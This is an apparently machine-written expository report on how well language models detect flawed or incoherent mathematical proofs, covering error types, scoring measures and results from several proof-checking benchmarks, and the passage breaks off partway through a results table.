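# Can language models detect mathematically sophisticated but incoherent arguments?

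## How a proof can look right and still fail

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from stated premises and reaches its conclusion by steps, each of which follows from what came before. Large language models write proofs, and people also ask them to judge proofs when grading exercises, reviewing papers, or checking technical work that nobody has time to read closely. A *checker* is a model, or a procedure built from models, that judges whether an argument establishes its conclusion. The hard cases for a checker are arguments that use correct notation and real theorems but prove nothing. According to The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao thinks flawed proofs by generative AI often look perfect on the surface, with errors that are subtle to spot but "really stupid" once found.

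A *flawed proof* is an argument that its author offers as a proof but that does not establish its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 journal editors. While reading the galley proofs of his own paper, one of them had found a serious mistake that the referee had missed. He withdrew the paper, and two years later someone else proved the result.

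### What a proof leaves out

About a century ago, David Hilbert gave proof an exact definition. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) presents a version in which a proof is a finite list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The list proves its last statement, Aₙ. Checking a proof takes patience but no insight, because each statement only has to be compared with the axioms and the statements before it.

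Hardly anyone writes mathematics this way, and Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article that keeps strictly to Hilbert's system. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, one would normally call them 2j and 2k and note that 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). A formal version would also have to cite the distributive law and the fact that j + k is a whole number, which readers don't need spelled out. Research papers skip far larger steps. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, found from interviews about refereeing that mathematicians often leave gaps intentionally. Greiffenhagen explains that they do so because a proof with every detail written out would be too long for other mathematicians to take in. Phrases such as "it is easy to see that" replace the missing lines and rely on a shared sense of what is routine.

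This is what makes checking hard. A reader who meets a gap has to decide whether the missing step exists, and the page does not settle that. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees called the gap the natural type of mistake, a spot where "a miracle happens" between line three and line four. Authors rarely plant such spots knowingly. The mistake sits in a place that looked obvious to them, since otherwise they would have found it. (Proof assistants such as Lean, in which a small trusted program checks every inference, bring Hilbert's standard back, but somebody first has to translate the text.)

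### Four kinds of failure

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists ten types of error in machine-written proofs, and *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a different ten. For checking a proof, it is more useful to group errors into broader categories based on where they occur and what it takes to see them.

**An unmet hypothesis.** A theorem guarantees its conclusion when certain conditions hold. An author can quote the conclusion correctly without establishing those conditions. Guo and colleagues give the examples of differentiating a function known only to be continuous and swapping a limit with an integral without justification. Nothing on the page is false in such a case, so a checker has to remember what the theorem requires and notice that part of it is missing.

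**A false intermediate claim.** Some proofs explicitly state something false. In one of Kong and colleagues' examples, a model's proof included the false claim that a number α was transcendental over the field with three elements, meaning that α is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with coefficients in that field. But α was by construction a root of such a polynomial. Guo and colleagues cite the inference from a < b and c < d to a − c < b − d. If a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 5, this gives 1 < −3. A checker can refute a claim of this sort with a single counterexample, without following the rest of the argument.

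**A missing case or a circular step.** A proof can fail even if every line is true. One that divides functions into those that are always positive, always zero and always negative leaves out functions that change sign. A circular argument uses its conclusion, or something equivalent to it, as a premise. In Kong and colleagues' collection, one model's attempt to verify that a relation had the defining properties of a partial order (a relation such as "divides" on the positive whole numbers) assumed along the way that it was one. To catch this, a checker must keep track of what the argument has established so far, possibly over many pages.

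An argument can be incoherent throughout even if every fact it cites is true. Suppose someone wants to prove that a set S of whole numbers contains infinitely many primes. They prove that S has positive density, meaning that it contains at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N as N grows. They then cite the Baire category theorem, a genuine result about dense subsets of certain spaces, and conclude that S contains infinitely many primes. But "dense" means something different in Baire's theorem, where a dense set is one that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the space. Positive density wouldn't imply the conclusion anyway, because the even numbers make up half of all whole numbers and include only one prime. Correcting one line would not repair the argument, because no version of it connects its parts.

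Neither of the two published lists includes this last kind. Kong and colleagues' annotators record the number of the first step at which a proof fails, which suits an argument with one faulty step much better than one whose steps don't connect at all. Evidence from such datasets therefore bears most directly on the first three kinds and only indirectly on incoherence.

### Slips and fatal errors

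Published proofs contain many small mistakes that mathematicians don't much mind. Greiffenhagen found that referees' reports almost always end with a list of typos and trivial errors, sometimes several pages long. A checker that rejected every text with an error would therefore reject most of mathematics.

Kong and colleagues distinguish fatal errors from recoverable ones. A *fatal* error, such as treating a necessary condition as sufficient, invalidates the overall chain of reasoning or prevents the proof from reaching its conclusion. A *recoverable* error, such as a slip in notation or a small algebraic mistake, can be fixed with a minor correction or a little extra justification, leaving the main strategy unchanged. In practice, an error is recoverable if a competent reader could repair it without inventing significant new mathematics.

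One proof in their collection has an error of each sort. The task was to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a fixed area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The model used the calculus of variations, which finds the curves whose perimeter does not change, to first order, under small deformations that preserve the area. In the sixth step it mixed up two sign conventions for curvature. This error is recoverable because the argument only needs the curvature to be constant, and changing its sign leaves it constant. In the tenth step the model concluded that the circle has the shortest perimeter because only circles meet the first-order condition, which the experts marked as a fatal error. A shortest curve must meet that condition, but the circle is guaranteed to be the shortest only if a shortest curve exists, and the model never proved that one does. The same gap can lead to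 a false conclusion, such as that 1 is the largest whole number. Let N be the largest whole number. If N were greater than 1, then N² would be larger still, so N must be 1. The mistake is assuming that a largest whole number exists. In the circle's case a shortest curve does exist and the conclusion is a well-known theorem, so a checker that looks only at the result will not find the error.

Readers can't always easily tell the two sorts of error apart. One referee in Greiffenhagen's files reported a gap but admitted not knowing how serious it was. Nick Katz attended Andrew Wiles's lectures on his proof of Fermat's last theorem without noticing a fundamental flaw. When Katz later refereed the proof, he sent Wiles many questions, which Wiles answered easily until one turned out to concern that flaw.

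Conventions also differ on how to grade proofs with only recoverable errors. Kong and colleagues label a proof correct only if the experts found no errors of either sort, even though under their own guidelines a recoverable error need not invalidate the proof. A checker that accepts a proof despite a recoverable sign error may therefore be marked wrong in their benchmark, even though many referees would agree with it.

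### A limit that does not pass through an integral

The following passage could come from a decent set of lecture notes.

> For n = 1, 2, 3, … let fₙ(x) = n x (1 − x²)ⁿ on the interval [0, 1]. Each fₙ is continuous and hence bounded. For every x in [0, 1] we have fₙ(x) → 0 as n → ∞. By Lebesgue's dominated convergence theorem, ∫₀¹ fₙ(x) dx → 0.

The first three sentences are correct. Every fₙ is zero at x = 0 and x = 1. For any x in between, 1 − x² is a fixed number smaller than 1, and its n-th power shrinks faster than the factor n grows. The theorem is also real, and its conclusion is that the limit can be moved inside the integral.

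But the integral is easy to compute exactly. Substitute u = 1 − x², so that x dx = −du/2:

∫₀¹ n x (1 − x²)ⁿ dx = (n/2) ∫₀¹ uⁿ du = n / (2(n + 1)).

This tends to 1/2. The passage has "proved" something false.

Math Counterexamples' *Counterexamples around Lebesgue's Dominated Convergence Theorem* states the theorem. If the functions fₙ converge at each point to a function f, and there is one function g, with a finite integral, such that |fₙ(x)| ≤ g(x) for all n and all x, then the integrals of fₙ converge to the integral of f. The only gap in the passage is that it gives a separate bound for each n rather than a single g that works for every n.

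No such bound exists. Setting the derivative to zero shows that fₙ peaks at x = 1/√(2n + 1), with a height that grows roughly like 0.43√n. The peak is about 4.3 high near x = 0.07 when n = 100, and about 43 high near x = 0.007 when n = 10,000. It also gets narrower as it moves towards zero, and the area under it stays close to 1/2. For any fixed x > 0, the peak eventually lies to the left of x, which is why fₙ(x) tends to 0.

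Growing peaks alone do not rule out an integrable g, because an integrable function can be unbounded near zero. To rule one out, take any x between 0 and 1/2, and let n be 1/x² rounded down to a whole number. Then nx is at least 3/(4x), and (1 − x²)ⁿ is at least (3/4)⁴, or about 0.32. Hence fₙ(x) is greater than 1/(5x), and so is any g that lies above all the fₙ. The integral of 1/(5x) from 0 to 1/2 is infinite, so g is not integrable.

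The extra step matters for judging a checker's reasons as well as its verdict. If the factor n is replaced by n^(3/4), the peaks still grow without limit, but every function in the sequence now lies below 1/√x, whose integral from 0 to 1 is 2. The theorem then applies, and the integrals tend to 0. A checker that rejected the original passage "because the functions are not uniformly bounded" would have reached the right verdict for a reason that would also lead it to reject a valid proof.

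The same omission does little harm in an exercise from Lam's *Quiz 9*, a marking scheme from New York University. The exercise deals with the functions n x⁴/(1 + n x⁴) on [0, 1], and a student loses up to two points for citing dominated convergence without showing that an integrable function dominates the sequence. The constant 1 does, so one added line repairs the answer, whereas no added line can repair the passage above. Both texts would have the same gap, so a checker has to do some mathematics of its own to find out which gap is fatal.

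### Scoring a checker

A checker can go wrong in two ways. *Wrongful acceptance* means passing a flawed proof, and *wrongful rejection* means turning down a valid one. Suppose a checker reads 200 proofs, of which experts consider 50 valid and 150 flawed, with these invented results:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 valid proofs | 45 | 5 (wrongful rejections) |
| 150 flawed proofs | 60 (wrongful acceptances) | 90 |

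Three measures summarise the table:

- Catch rate = flawed proofs rejected / all flawed proofs = 90/150 = 60%.
- Pass rate for valid proofs = valid proofs accepted / all valid proofs = 45/50 = 90%.
- Balanced accuracy = (catch rate + pass rate for valid proofs) / 2 = 75%.

Balanced accuracy keeps a checker from scoring well just by accepting every proof. If nine proofs in ten are valid, such a checker is right 90% of the time but catches none of the invalid ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

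The chance that an accepted proof is sound also depends on what share of the proofs being checked are flawed, so none of the three measures gives it. In the table, the checker accepts 105 proofs, of which 60, or 57%, are flawed. If the same checker were given 150 valid proofs and 50 flawed ones, it would accept 155 at the same rates, of which 20, or 13%, would be flawed.

Papers differ on which class counts as "positive", so "false positive" can mean either kind of mistake. Kong and colleagues use it both ways. In their error analysis it means accepting a flawed proof, while in their grading instructions it means objecting to a sound step. This report uses "wrongful acceptance" and "wrongful rejection" throughout.

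Summary scores need the same care. Kong and colleagues' main score, Balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed proofs caught and the share of valid proofs accepted. It is much lower than the plain average, called balanced accuracy, when those two rates are far apart. On verdicts alone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs in their 2026 test and caught 37.9% of the flawed ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 67% and a Balanced F1 of 54.4.

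## Accepting or rejecting a whole proof

The simplest checker is a single call to a language model. A person gives the model a problem and a proposed proof, with instructions to read the proof carefully. The model returns a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", usually with some explanation. A variant asks for a grade, most often on the 0-to-7 scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The person can also add a *reference solution*, a proof known to be correct, or a *marking scheme* (or rubric), which lists the key steps and the points for each.

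Published scores on this task range from worse than guessing to about as good as a second human grader. The spread comes partly from the models and partly from how researchers build the tests.

### How the tests are built

Testing a checker requires proofs whose validity is already known. Most of the proofs in current tests come from language models, which produce many flawed ones. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen people, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their country's IMO selection, labelled the proofs correct or incorrect over four weeks.

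Two people labelled about a tenth of these proofs and agreed 90.4% of the time. If graders err independently with probability p, two of them agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them. A perfect checker would therefore match such labels only about 95% of the time, and it would be marked wrong for catching flaws that the grader had missed.

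Damaging correct proofs is another way to get labelled examples. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and inserted errors that should each lower the grade by a known number of points. This lets researchers choose the type of error, but planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make unprompted. People also find it harder to agree on a grade than on a verdict. Two annotators gave the same grade to only 58% of the 48 resulting solutions, though they were within one point of each other on 85%.

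Researchers who start from grades also have to decide which grades count as "correct". Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written proofs with human grades from 0 to 7. Under their guidelines, a 6 means a proof is almost correct, with minor errors. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, count only a 7 as correct in their main results. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, also counts a 6. Both studies use the same 1,000 proofs, so a checker that accepts a proof graded 6 is wrong by Naik, Shabadi and colleagues' main standard but right by Grayzel's.

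### What the 2025 tests found

In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade eleven models' attempts at that year's USAMO (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and most averaged 2 or less. The researchers then tried to replace the experts with three models, each given the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of grading.

OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, about 22 times the 0.9 that the experts gave them. The ratio is so large partly because the experts' score was close to zero, but 19.5 points is still nearly the credit for three complete solutions. Claude 3.7 graded about as leniently. A newer OpenAI model, o4-mini, came much closer to the experts on some proofs, giving the top-scoring model 12.0 points where they gave 12.6, but it gave OpenAI's o1-pro 12.8 points instead of 1.2. Overall, after allowing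 for the experts' grades, o4-mini awarded 41.3% more points to OpenAI's models than to others.

Models have since become far better at writing proofs. According to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems of the 2026 IMO, under a standard that gave full marks only for a complete argument. The grading had also changed, with a frontier model other than the one that wrote the proof auditing each attempt and three past IMO medallists reviewing the audits. The improvement in proof writing makes the older tests dated, because their flawed proofs come from much weaker models than the ones whose proofs people now need to check.

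The Open Proof Corpus reported much better proof checking by language models than *Proof or Bluff?* had. Dekoninck and colleagues tested the models on 292 of its proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5, which they added after its release in August 2025, matched the human labels on 89.3% of the proofs in a single reading and on 90.8% by a vote over five readings, about as often as two human graders agreed with each other. The researchers attributed the difference from the earlier failure to newer models, more problems, clearer prompts and the easier task of accepting or rejecting a proof instead of grading it.

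These figures are accuracies, so they don't show how many of the mistakes were wrongful acceptances and how many were wrongful rejections. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, below the 64% that rejecting every proof would have scored.

Three of the four models that judged both their own and each other's proofs did worst on their own. OpenAI's o3 reached the right verdict on 76.9% of its own proofs and on at least 84.8% of those by each of the other three. A more recent result from *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test on theorems from theoretical computer science, is consistent with this. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated judgments were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so unanimity did little to separate its good proofs from its bad ones. Critiques by a different model worked better: the correct proof ranked higher in 85% to 90% of random pairs of one correct and one incorrect proof.

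Grading a proof was harder for models than accepting or rejecting it. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, which contains 435 proofs, one by each of three models for each of 145 problems from six major competitions. Five experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7, using marking schemes drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given only the problem and the proof, o3 assigned grades that differed from the experts' by 1.7 points on average. Its average grade was 0.9 points higher than theirs.

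On IMO-GradingBench, Luong and colleagues asked models to sort proofs into four classes corresponding to grades of 7, 4–6, 1–3, and 0. The classes were roughly equal in size, so guessing would score about 25%. The best model, o3, scored 54.0%.

In the same paper, however, an automatic grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 with human grades. It had a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. Each correlation compared 14 models' average scores on 30 problems. Mistakes on individual proofs largely cancel in such averages, so a grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on any particular proof. Luong and colleagues recommend using their grader alongside human checking.

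Scores on the same thousand proofs were much higher in 2026, but the rise from 54% does not measure progress in checking. The 2026 models had a reference solution, and Grayzel counted only whether their grades fell on the right side of the pass mark. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass or fail decision 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that cost about a hundredth as much to run as Opus, did no worse. Failing every proof would have scored 71.5%.

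Grayzel ran the cheaper models on all thousand proofs. Based on the published figures, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 89% of the proofs graded 6 or 7 and rejected about 82% of the others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was stricter, accepting 81% and rejecting about 90%. Their balanced accuracies are nearly the same, at about 85% and 86%, so the choice between them depends on which kind of mistake matters more.

### University mathematics

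Competition problems are self-contained and have short solutions. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 272 problems at the level of late undergraduate and early graduate courses, from ten fields including analysis, abstract algebra and graph theory. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight evaluators, all with doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, spent over 1,000 hours grading them from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows a missing edge case or a thin explanation but no error in reasoning.

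The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven models then graded the same proofs. The table shows the three models for which Gonzalez and colleagues discuss both the overall pass rate and the share of flawed proofs each accepted.

| Checker | Share of all proofs passed | Catch rate | Pass rate for valid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 60.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 62.0% | about 91% |
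| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 25.2% | about 98% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the other columns and the experts' pass rate.)

Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest case of inflation, since it passed three-quarters of the proofs that the experts had failed. Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as the closest match to the experts' pass rate, but this is partly because its wrong rejections offset some of its wrong acceptances. Out of every 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677 and fail 323. DeepSeek-V3 would reject 83 of the 677 and accept 128 of the 323, so it would pass 722 in total. Its balanced accuracy is 74%, slightly below the 77% of GPT-5.2 Pro, whose overall pass rate is further from the experts'.

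A model's average scores can be too high in one field and too low in another. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.36 above the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored 0.30 above. DeepSeek-V3 exceeded the experts' average by at most 0.20 in any field, and Claude Opus 4.5 by at most 0.18. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored about 0.15 below the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept unstated steps in a standard contour integration, while models require every step to be written out.

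They also suggest that models reward combinatorial arguments for looking rigorous. This may be right, but a simpler effect must contribute. The models that wrote the proofs struggled with combinatorics. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote passing proofs for 27.3% of the combinatorics problems and all of the differential equations problems. A lenient grader has more room to inflate scores in a field where more of the proofs are bad.

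All seven models missed a circular argument in one proof. The proof concerned the field ℚ(√5), which consists of the numbers a + b√5 with a and b rational, and the maps φ from this field to itself that preserve addition and multiplication. Its argument that φ(q) = q for every rational q already assumed this equation. The expert gave the proof 0.5, while several models gave it full marks.

The claim is true and has a short proof. Since φ(1) = 1, adding 1 to itself gives φ(n) = n for whole numbers, and dividing gives the same for fractions. A checker that has already learned this fact may find nothing wrong, because each statement on the page is correct.

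These results are all for models from 2025 or earlier. But Kong and colleagues tested newer models on advanced proofs and found that several of them also accepted most of the flawed ones.

### Consistency and the wording of the prompt

Naik and colleagues published the most systematic comparison in April 2026. They tested two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models, GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (35 and 122 billion). The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena, the last of which has yes-or-no labels. The researchers gave the models no reference solutions or marking schemes.

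Averaged over the datasets and three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting. Nearly all of the gap between small and large models came from wrongful acceptance, which was 13.3 percentage points higher on average for the small models. Wrongful rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

The researchers also ran every check three times and recorded how often all three verdicts were the same, which they call self-consistency. Small models scored up to about 25 points lower than larger ones on this measure. More reasoning made every model more consistent.

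Consistency is useful to anyone who relies on a verdict, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a checker that accepted every proof would be perfectly consistent. On ProofBench, the smaller Qwen model had a balanced accuracy of 75.5% and gave the same verdict in all three runs on 76.8% of the proofs. If each run had an independent 75.5% chance of being right on every proof, all three would agree only 0.755³ + 0.245³ ≈ 44% of the time. The actual rate is far higher, so many of the mistakes must recur whenever the model reads the same proof, and running it again will not expose them.

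Changing the prompt had a larger effect than changing the model. One prompt gave few instructions, another used a general seven-point scale, and the third, GIMO, required a strict step-by-step evaluation. With GIMO, wrongful acceptance fell close to zero for most models, but they also rejected many valid proofs. The balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning fell by 27.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates at which a model accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones. Only the first rate fell, so it must have dropped by around 50 percentage points.

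Naik and colleagues suspect that a model working line by line misses the wider structure that would resolve an apparent gap. A proof may use a bound on one page and justify it on the next, for instance. A demand for strictness can also simply lower the threshold for complaint. A high catch rate under such a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has found the errors. (Naik and colleagues later combined several specialised prompts to get around the problem.)

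In contrast, Gonzalez and colleagues found that instructions seemed to matter little. They had GPT-5.2 Pro grade the same proofs under two rubrics, one that allowed standard graduate-level theorems and one that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. The correlation with the experts' grades was 0.69 under the permissive rubric and 0.67 under the restrictive one. The experts had graded under the permissive rubric, so the correlation should have fallen further if the model had obeyed the restrictive one. The two findings are compatible, because a model can easily follow a general instruction to be strict by rejecting more proofs, but to follow a rule about which theorems a proof may use, it has to apply the rule at each step.

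### Newer results

By August 2026, reported accuracy on competition-style proofs had not improved much. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on 88.3% of expert-labelled olympiad-style proofs and 87.0% of expert-labelled university-level textbook proofs, judging them directly without other tools. GPT-5 had scored 89.3% the year before, but on different proofs, so the two numbers can't show a trend. All the proofs in *FaithSieve* came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the subtler errors of current models could well be harder to catch.

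*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports a much lower error rate for a specially trained checker, a version of Nvidia's Nemotron that accepts a proof only if eight separate judgments all approve it. In one test, it accepted about 1.1% of the incorrect proofs, or two of roughly 180. In a run on 30 problems, 23 of the 25 proofs it accepted were fully correct. The labels, however, came from a jury of other models. If the jury misses the same flaw as the checker, the acceptance counts as correct, and the measured error rate will be too low.

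The general-purpose models in the expert-graded tests all date from before August 2026, so their scores may understate what the newest ones can do.

### What a reference solution or marking scheme adds

A marking scheme identifies the essential steps of an argument for a checker. One USAMO problem in ProofBench is to prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. Its scheme awards one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for applying the pigeonhole principle, two for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and two for proving that the roots therefore cannot all be real and distinct. It also caps the grade at 3 if the proof stops after the pigeonhole step. Without a scheme, a checker has to work out how much of the proof a partial argument completes.

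Ma and colleagues measured how much a marking scheme and a reference solution improve grading. With both, o3's average error on ProofBench fell from 1.7 points to just under 1, and it no longer tended to grade too generously. GPT-5's error fell from 1.7 to about 1.1. Most of the improvement came from the marking scheme, and the reference solution helped much less on its own. Grading improved most on weak proofs. On proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 points, o3 without either aid scored 1.7 points too high on average.

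Part of the improvement may come from the experts' marking scheme showing the model how they prefer to award points. When Ma and colleagues replaced that scheme with a newly generated one for the same problems, o3's grades moved further from the experts'. Two reasonable schemes can divide seven points differently, and a model given the experts' scheme can copy their division as well as follow the mathematics.

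A reference solution seems to add little when a model only has to accept or reject a proof. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their checkers the official solutions and found small changes in both directions, none of them significant. GPT-5 went from 89.3% to 89.0%, and o3 from 83.1% to 85.9%. Grayzel, however, suspects that the reference explains why cheap models kept up with expensive ones in his test, when they had trailed by about ten points in Naik and colleagues' test without one. This is a guess, because he did not run his models without the reference and the two studies used different cutoffs between pass and fail.

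In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues used their USAMO solutions with planted errors to compare grading with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. They measured agreement on grades with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Their human annotators reached 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70 even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. A few small models did better without the extra material, because they could not follow the reference solution and made things up. The test contains only 48 solutions to six problems, too few to rank models reliably, but the drop in agreement without the extra material is large.

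Someone checking new mathematics has neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. A reference solution would be another proof of the theorem, and anyone who had one would have much less need to check the proof under review. Writing a marking scheme requires knowing which steps matter, and Ospanov and colleagues say that how to write a good one without a reference solution is an open problem. Their own work assumes that both exist, and they say this assumption fails for the peer review of new theorems.

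Naik and colleagues' figures fit that situation better, since their models had only the problem and the proof. But the problems came from olympiads, and a frontier model could solve many of them unaided. A model that can find its own solution has something close to a reference, which may also be why the official solutions helped so little in Dekoninck and colleagues' experiment. The lack of a reference might matter much more for a research theorem that the model could not prove itself.

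There is little evidence from research-level proofs. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tests models on theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. One of its authors reviewed ten accepted proofs that GPT-5.5 had written with feedback from a verifier model, and found all ten correct. That is encouraging, but even if a quarter of all accepted proofs were flawed, a sample of ten would contain no flawed proofs about one time in eighteen. The review also covered only accepted proofs, so it gives no estimate of how many valid proofs the verifier rejected.

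## Finding the error itself

By most of the scores above, a checker succeeds if it rejects a flawed proof, whatever its reason. But a checker can object to a sound line and miss the false one. Its verdict is then right by luck, its objection doesn't help the author repair the proof, and it might reject a valid proof for the same bad reason.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave models 300 machine-generated logic proofs, 53 of which they had corrupted. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 300, including the 247 valid ones. It therefore caught every corrupted proof, but it pointed to the faulty step in only 2% of them.

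Any measure that includes the pass rate for valid proofs would expose a model like this. A model that judges fairly well overall but gives bad reasons for a third of its rejections is harder to notice. Finding such models requires testing the *rationale*, the reasons a checker gives for its verdict, including where it places the error. To run that test, someone first has to establish where each flawed proof fails.

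### The first wrong step

In the simplest test of this kind, a model reads a proof split into numbered steps and gives the number of the first wrong one. ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024) uses this format. Its problems range from school arithmetic to olympiad level, and only about a tenth are open-ended. Most of the others have a single final answer, which a model might already know from its training data.

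*HARD2VERIFY* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from ten olympiad-level competitions, and the researchers kept 200 of the solutions. Fifty-two annotators labelled all 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators marked a step incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if its own reasoning was sound. By this standard, 780 steps were incorrect, and the published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout.

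In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point and concluded that their coefficients matched. An annotator objected that equality at one point does not make the polynomials identical. (For example, x and x² are equal at x = 1.) ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the models tested, accepted the step without mentioning the problem.

Older checkers were far worse at finding the first error on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, had a balanced F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

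Pandit and colleagues also asked models to label every step. A model that labels any step incorrect has rejected the solution, and its first such label shows where it thinks the solution goes wrong. The published rates imply these counts for the 158 flawed solutions:

| Checker | Flawed solutions rejected | First wrong step located |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 | 81 |
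| gpt-oss-120B | 126 | 81 |
| o3 | 120 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 38 |

GPT-5 located first errors more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the two scored nearly the same on verdicts. GPT-5 put the first error in the wrong place in 41 of its 148 rejections, and Gemini did so in 62 of 143. Some of these rejections may still be justified, since a checker can miss the first error and find a real one later. GPT-5 did no better when asked only for the first wrong step. It found that step in 99 solutions, compared with 107 when it had to label every step. Pandit and colleagues suspect that labeling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely.

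Step numbers cannot describe every error. According to the annotation guidelines for Hard2Verify, a proof that omits a case has no concrete step to mark for that error. Incoherent arguments pose a similar problem because each step may be true.

The first error may also be unimportant. In the proof about the circle's perimeter described earlier, a recoverable sign error came before the fatal one. A checker that found only the sign error would get full marks on a test that requires just the first error.

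### VerifierBench

For this reason Kong and colleagues had experts annotate the whole chain of reasoning, up to the first fatal error if there was one. The experts recorded that error, any recoverable errors before it, an explanation and suggested corrections. The resulting dataset, VerifierBench, contains 888 model-written proofs for problems from sources such as undergraduate examinations, doctoral qualifying examinations and textbooks. The experts could see models' assessments while they worked. They were told not to trust these by default, but seeing them may still have biased some labels towards the models' assessments.

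The researchers deliberately chose proofs that were hard to judge. Several strong models wrote proofs for each problem, and an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judged each proof several times. The researchers measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its verdicts. If a share p of the verdicts are "correct", the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of the model's verdicts is 0 when they all agree, about 0.54 when seven out of eight do, and 1 when they split evenly. Kong and colleagues dropped proofs that were trivial for the model to judge and kept plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. Experts with doctoral-level training then removed malformed proofs.

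A second model, gpt-oss-120b, scores each rationale by comparing it with the experts' annotation. An objection matches if it concerns the same step, gives materially the same reason and is supported by the proof's text. A rejection scores 1 if it covers all the relevant errors without a material false alarm, 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds minor false alarms, and 0.5 if it matches poorly. A wrong verdict scores 0. For proofs with only recoverable errors, 0.75 means the checker found some of them.

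The second model's assessments of the rationales matched human assessments 96.7% of the time, even though it was one of the weakest checkers in the main test. Its task is much easier than checking a proof, because the experts have already found the errors. But it has to take their annotation as correct, so a checker gets no credit for finding a real error they missed.

The table gives the results of the 2026 test, averaged over four responses per proof, with pass and catch rates in percent. The pass rates are based only on verdicts. Also counting rationales changes them by at most 0.2 points, except for Claude Opus 4.8, whose pass rate falls to 93.8%.

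| Checker | Pass rate for valid proofs | Catch rate (verdict) | Catch rate (with reasons) | Balanced F1 (verdict) | Balanced F1 (with reasons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
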